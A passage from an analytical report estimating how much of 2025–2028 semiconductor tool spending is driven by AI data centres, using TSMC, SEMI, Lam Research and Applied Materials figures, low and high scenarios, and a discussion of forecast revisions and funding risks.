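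Output can grow without new tools, though, and TSMC reported higher utilisation in 2025. If existing lines produced half of the extra output and new lines supplied all of AI's extra wafers, AI's share of the new capacity would be 31%. Rising wafer prices could also have inflated the 53%. Tools bought in 2025 mostly affect output later, when TSMC expects accelerators to make up more of its growth. The 15% is therefore weak evidence about 2025 spending, but it counts against assuming that AI took nearly all the new logic capacity.

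The wafer count leaves out several things that affect spending:

- Chipmakers also pay for replacements and upgrades that add no wafers.
- New capacity differs in price. TSMC says capacity for 1,000 wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, without giving a figure. Phone chips are among the early users of 2 nm, which lowers AI's share of spending.
- AI can take over capacity from phones. TSMC has been converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm wafers, which costs less than building a new line. If AI's additional wafers come from phone customers, they require no new tools at all, unless the phone customers then need capacity elsewhere.

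Demand for accelerator wafers has been growing fast enough to make such transfers likely. TSMC projected that this demand would increase 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or about 82% a year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

### A low and a high estimate for 2025

The table below uses these shares to give an illustrative range for AI's part of 2025 WFE. Each estimate is spending on logic, DRAM and packaging tools for AI data centres, excluding AI phones and PCs, divided by SEMI's figure of $116.9 billion.

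| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic tools, US$ billion | 23.4 | 31.3 |
| AI share of those tools | 12% | 60% |
| DRAM tools, US$ billion | 23.4 | 27.9 |
| AI share of those tools | 15% | 60% |
| Advanced packaging tools, US$ billion | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI share of those tools | 90% | 90% |
| AI-driven spending, US$ billion | 9.0 | 38.2 |
| **AI share of WFE** | **8%** | **33%** |

The low case sets the logic and DRAM totals at 20% of WFE each, based on Tokyo Electron's forecast for spending outside China. The high case uses SEMI's full DRAM figure and half of its foundry and logic figure, excluding packaging, in line with Tokyo Electron's even split between advanced and mature processes.

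The low AI shares are Epoch's 12% of logic production and Hill's 15% of DRAM wafer starts. The high logic share comes from TSMC's five-year revenue forecast. The high DRAM share, 60%, is an assumption based on SemiAnalysis's report that most new DRAM capacity goes to HBM.

Nearly all of the gap between 8% and 33% comes from the AI shares used. Combining the low shares with the high spending totals gives only 9%. The estimate therefore depends mainly on whether AI's share of new investment is closer to its share of current production or to its share of expected growth.

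The low case would be about right if AI's share of production had stopped rising, but the near-doubling of the HBM market in 2025 suggests it hadn't. The high case treats every leading-edge tool as added capacity, although chipmakers bought some to replace or upgrade old ones. It also assumes that TSMC's forecast holds for other logic makers. The high case could still be too low because it leaves out NAND. Assigning 20% of NAND tools to AI would add about two percentage points.

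### How 12% can become 60%

Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Much of the gap between these figures and Epoch's 12% for 2025 arises because Epoch's denominator combines 3 nm with the larger 5 nm family. In 2025 Nvidia made its main accelerators on the 5 nm family, while phone and PC chips dominated 3 nm. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and most of Google's TPUs use 3 nm.

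The numerator changes too. Chiam and colleagues include the central processors and networking chips in AI systems, which Epoch leaves out.

A rough conversion makes the two estimates easier to compare. Epoch reports that SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 3 nm shipments at about 385,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. If TSMC kept up that pace throughout 2026, AI's 60% share of 3 nm output would be about 920,000 wafers. That would be 25% of combined 3 nm and 5 nm output if 5 nm output stayed at its 2025 level, not counting any AI chips still made at 5 nm. This share is about double Epoch's 12% and close to Hill's estimate that data centres account for about 30% of leading-edge wafer demand.

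The forecast for 2027 implies that AI will displace other customers. For AI's share of 3 nm wafers to rise from 60% to 86% without other customers getting fewer, TSMC would have to nearly triple its 3 nm output in a year. Chiam and colleagues instead expect phone chips to move to 2 nm, partly as planned and partly because 3 nm capacity is tight. AI demand would then indirectly cause some of the spending on 2 nm tools for phone chips, and neither Epoch's method nor the 8% to 33% range counts that spending.

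## Forecasts of future spending and of AI's part in it

Forecasts of tool spending have to start from demand, because chip counts describe only past production. In October 2025 Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, estimated that every $100 billion of additional data-centre investment leads to roughly $8 billion of WFE spending, according to AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation (LRCX) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The estimate covers tools for processors and accelerators, HBM, NAND storage drives and advanced packaging.

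Lam's earlier version of the rule, from 2023, was that each additional percentage point of AI servers in data centres would add $1 billion to $1.5 billion of WFE, according to AllMind's *LRCX Q4 2023 Earnings Call* (2023). If AI servers went from 5% to 15% of all servers, for example, chipmakers would buy another $10 billion to $15 billion of tools. That rule goes out of date as each server comes to hold more chips and memory. The newer rule uses data-centre spending in dollars, which goes up if Nvidia raises its prices, even though the number of wafers doesn't.

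### Two readings of Lam's ratio

"Incremental" could mean that every $100 billion spent on AI data centres requires $8 billion of tools. If cloud companies spend $600 billion on AI in 2026, the tools would then cost $48 billion. *Lam Projects Wafer-Fabrication Equipment Spending Above $200 Billion in 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October Lam put total wafer-fabrication equipment (WFE) spending for 2026 in the mid-$150 billion range, so the tools would make up 31% of WFE.

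It could also mean that WFE rises by $8 billion for every $100 billion by which annual data-centre spending rises. If cloud AI spending went from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026, WFE would rise by $16 billion. In Lam's figures, total WFE rises by about $45 billion between those years, so AI would explain 36% of the growth, though this reading doesn't give AI's share of total WFE.

Archer dropped the word "incremental" when an analyst asked about the ratio, which slightly favours the first reading. The same analyst put WFE at a mid-teens percentage of chip sales across the industry. At 15%, $8 billion of tools corresponds to $53 billion of chips, or just over half of a $100 billion data-centre budget. That seems plausible, though Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, said he didn't know precisely how much of the $100 billion went on chips. The ratio may therefore just be the industry's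 average tool spending applied to the chips in a data centre. That average could be quite wrong for accelerators, which sell for far more than they cost to manufacture.

On the first reading, each extra $100 billion of data-centre spending adds about five percentage points to AI's share of 2026 WFE. The choice of WFE forecast can change the share by about as much. Lam's first forecast for 2026 was $135 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and $48 billion is 36% of that. The share falls to 31% only because Lam raised its forecast, so the cloud budget and the WFE total need to come from about the same date. Meta forecast 2026 capital expenditure of $135 billion to $145 billion, according to EconoTimes. If all of it went on AI data centres, Lam's ratio would imply about $11 billion of spending on tools, or 7% of WFE.

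The estimate also depends on timing, because a chipmaker has to install and test a tool before production starts, and chips from the finished wafers then take months to reach a data centre. Most tools bought in 2026 will therefore make chips for data centres equipped in 2027 or later. If AI data-centre spending rose by 30% to $780 billion in 2027, the tools needed to supply it would cost $62 billion, or 40% of 2026 spending on wafer fab equipment (WFE).

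The lag also provides a check on the first reading. Chipmakers would have bought many of the tools used to make chips for 2026's data centres in 2025, when $48 billion was 41% of SEMI's WFE total. That is well above the 33% in the high estimate based on chip production. Chipmakers probably made many of the data centres' chips on tools they already owned. If so, the first reading overstates the new tools that a given data centre requires.

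### Applied's new market mix

Applied Materials has described how it expects the mix of tool spending to change. For several years it modeled WFE as a third leading-edge foundry-logic, a third memory and a third ICAPS, its term for chips for uses such as cars, power control and sensors. Memory was split evenly between DRAM and NAND, according to Applied Materials' *DRAM and Advanced Packaging Master Class* (2026), so leading-edge logic and DRAM together made up half of WFE.

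In June 2026 Applied said it now expected leading-edge chips to account for well over half of foundry-logic spending, and DRAM spending to be well over twice NAND spending. If foundry-logic stays at two thirds of WFE, leading-edge logic would account for more than 33% of WFE and DRAM for more than 22%, or about 56% together. Lowering the foundry-logic share to 60%, close to its share in SEMI's 2026 forecast, changes the total only slightly, to 57%.

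The combined figure is an upper limit on AI's share of WFE through leading-edge chips and DRAM. It could be well above 56%, since Applied said "well over" both times. Leading-edge chips and DRAM would make up 65% of WFE if leading-edge chips took 60% of foundry-logic spending and DRAM took 2.8 times as much as NAND, the ratio in SEMI's forecast for 2026.

Applied attributes the new mix to AI, but the shift from 50% to 56% or more is a change in a planning model and may not match any change in actual spending. By SEMI's count, DRAM tools were already outselling NAND tools two to one in 2024. The forecast is more useful as a sign of how much Applied's expectations have changed. The company once expected chip sales to reach $1 trillion a year by 2030 and now expects that in 2026.

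### Forecasts that kept rising

In December 2024 SEMI forecast total equipment sales of $139 billion for 2026. In July 2025 it lowered its forecast slightly, to $138.1 billion, and warned that trade policy might slow growth. In December 2025 it raised the forecast to $145 billion and predicted $156 billion for 2027. By July 2026 it expected $165.9 billion for 2026, more than it had predicted for 2027.

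| Forecast for 2026, US$ billion | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change from first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total equipment sales | 139 | 138.1 | 165.9 | +26.9 |
| WFE | 123 | 122.1 | 143.9 | +20.9 |
| WFE for foundry and logic | 69.3 | 69.0 | 78.0 | +8.7 |
| WFE for DRAM | 22.0* | 23.3* | 38.8 | +16.8 |
| WFE for NAND | 15.1 | 15.0 | 13.9 | −1.2 |
| Test equipment | 9.7* | 9.8* | 15.3 | +5.6 |
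| Assembly and packaging equipment | 7.0* | 6.2* | 6.7 | −0.3 |

*Starred figures follow from SEMI's growth rates.*

SEMI's forecasts for 2025 were also too low. SEMI (2023) predicted sales of $124 billion, and a year later it cut that to $121 billion. Actual sales were $135.1 billion. This record covers a boom, so it is weak evidence of how well SEMI would foresee a downturn.

SEMI's July forecast puts total equipment sales at $229.5 billion in 2028, including about $200 billion of WFE. Toolmakers have since forecast that WFE will reach that level a year earlier. Lam said in October 2026 that WFE would exceed $200 billion in 2027, with the fastest growth in DRAM, and KLA, an American maker of inspection tools, gave the same figure a week later (Chen, 2026, *KLA*). SEMI's July growth rates imply only about $175 billion for 2027. Lam and KLA hear the same plans from the same few customers,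 so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

SEMI's factory-by-factory count has also risen. It covers front-end equipment for plants that use 300-millimetre wafers, the size chipmakers use for leading-edge logic and memory. In October 2026 SEMI forecast that spending on this equipment would rise 31% to $149 billion in 2026 and reach $227 billion in 2029, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). The 2026 figure is higher than SEMI's July forecast for WFE at all wafer sizes. SEMI compiles the two forecasts differently, and three more months of rising orders may also explain some of the gap.

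The same outlook covers buildings, which equipment forecasts leave out. SEMI expects construction spending on 300-millimetre plants to reach $47.5 billion in 2026 and $68.4 billion in 2028. Buildings make up about a quarter of the $196.5 billion forecast for buildings and equipment together in 2026. AI's share of equipment spending can't simply be applied to buildings, because chipmakers put up buildings before they buy the tools. A chipmaker that starts building a plant in 2026 is planning for what it expects to sell around 2028.

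### How much of the increase is due to AI

SEMI's forecasts link the growth to AI but do not estimate AI's percentage share of it. When SEMI raised its forecast in December 2025, its chief executive, Ajit Manocha, said investment to support AI demand had been stronger than expected since the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sales of chip production equipment to reach $156 billion by 2027*.

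DRAM tools account for about three fifths of the upward revision in SEMI's forecasts between December 2024 and July 2026. SEMI had expected DRAM tool sales to grow 10% in 2025 and 6% in 2026. They grew about 43% in 2025, and SEMI now expects another 39% in 2026. It names HBM as a main reason, but in the June 2026 quarter Lam's DRAM customers were also spending on the ordinary memory used in servers, PCs and phones, according to Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026).

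High memory prices give DRAM makers a reason to expand, whatever products the memory goes into. In October 2026 DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese outlet that published Chen's report, attributed Samsung's record quarter to higher prices rather than more chips. AI helped cause the shortage behind those prices, so part of the DRAM makers' expansion is an indirect effect of AI. Tool prices may have risen too. Lam listed pricing among the reasons for its higher profit margin in the June quarter, and if other toolmakers also charged more, some of the growth in WFE spending reflects higher prices rather than extra capacity.

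Chinese spending is easier to separate from AI demand, and it has repeatedly exceeded forecasts. SEMI predicted in both December 2024 and July 2025 that Chinese purchases would fall in 2025, but they were flat. In October 2025 Lam expected China to provide less than 30% of its revenue in 2026. The share for the first nine months of 2026 was about 32%, calculated from the percentages in Statementdog and the $2.88 billion for the September quarter in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lam Research beat estimates but shares sold off after Q1 2027 filing* (2026). China supplied roughly a fifth of the growth in Lam's revenue between the September quarters of 2025 and 2026. Some of that money came from multinational companies with plants in China, and some of the tools will make chips for AI. Even so, China's contribution is large enough to matter, although Lam's own commentary is almost entirely about AI.

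The effect of subsidies on where chipmakers build is clearer than their effect on how much they build in total. SEMI expects 300-millimetre equipment spending in the Americas to rise from $18.1 billion in 2026 to $40.6 billion in 2029, accounting for 29% of the worldwide increase. In its July forecast, it cited government incentives and efforts to spread production across regions as reasons for growth outside China, Taiwan and Korea. If a subsidised American plant replaces one the company would otherwise have built in Taiwan, the subsidy adds little to the world total. But if governments pay for plants that duplicate capacity elsewhere, total spending rises even if AI demand stays the same.

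Lam's ratio suggests that AI data centres don't account for all of the growth in WFE. Lam's WFE figures rise by about $45 billion from 2025 to 2026 and by at least as much again from 2026 to 2027. At $8 billion of tools per $100 billion of data-centre investment, AI could account for all of this only if annual data-centre investment rose by about $560 billion in 2026 and by at least as much again in 2027. Either other demand is contributing a good deal, or AI data centres require more tools per dollar than Lam estimated in 2025. The second is quite possible, since chipmakers that expect several years of growth will buy tools ahead of it.

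SEMI's forecast can still give a rough idea of how AI's share might change. Suppose AI accounted for 20% of the $116.9 billion of WFE in 2025, near the middle of the range estimated from chip production, and accounts for 60% of the growth to $200 billion in 2028. AI-driven spending in 2028 would then be $73 billion, or 37% of the total. AI's share would be 28% if it accounted for 40% of the growth, and 45% if it accounted for 80%, the share of 2026 growth that Applied attributed to AI-driven areas. These growth shares are assumptions, but even the largest leaves AI below half of WFE in 2028.

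### Cleanrooms, financing and the danger of a plateau

The cleanroom shortage has held back spending without reducing demand. On Lam's January 2026 call, UBS analyst Tim Arcuri suggested that normal spending for the level of chip sales would be about $150 billion in 2026, so the shortage might be reducing spending by $15 billion. Bettinger declined to estimate the amount because chipmakers were still looking for extra space. By October, Lam's forecast had passed Arcuri's $150 billion, but Lam still said cleanrooms and some components would limit spending in 2027. More space should open that year, when SEMI expects 23 new 300-millimetre plants or lines to start operating or ship their first wafers, up from 13 in 2026, according to Evertiq.

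Such delays mostly move spending into later years, which supports the forecasts for 2027. They also make current orders harder to interpret. A chipmaker that fears being short of tools when its building is ready may order early, and early orders look the same as higher demand.

Funding is a more serious risk. In October 2026 Meta reported negative free cash flow of $2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes, which means its operations did not bring in enough cash to cover its investment. A company in that position has to draw on savings or raise money from investors, and it can keep expanding only while they are willing to provide it. Investors were already nervous about toolmakers, and Lam's shares fell on 21 October immediately after it reported results above expectations. The same doubts would matter much more if they made it harder for cloud companies to borrow, since a lower share price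 at Lam does not cancel any orders.

The best evidence that demand will last comes from chipmakers' commitments. Lam said in mid-2026 that its customers could see demand unusually far ahead, had announced multi-year construction schedules and were working with it to secure tools for the new space. Some have made down payments, which were the largest reason that Lam's deferred revenue, money received or billed before it counts as sales, rose by $213 million in the June quarter. That increase is small compared with quarterly revenue of $6.72 billion, and down payments had fallen by about $500 million in the last quarter of 2025. New buildings are a firmer commitment, but an owner can still leave part of a cleanroom empty and delay buying the tools, which cost more than the building.

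Tool orders could weaken even if AI spending didn't fall. If data-centre spending rose from $600 billion to $800 billion and then stayed there, the increase would add $16 billion to tool purchases in the first year and nothing in the next, on the second reading of Lam's ratio. Tool spending could even drop, because chipmakers that already had enough capacity for $800 billion of data centres a year would need new machines mainly for replacements and new process generations. The forecasts of $200 billion or more therefore depend on AI demand continuing to grow. If cloud companies only kept spending at their record level, chipmakers could end up with more tools than they need.
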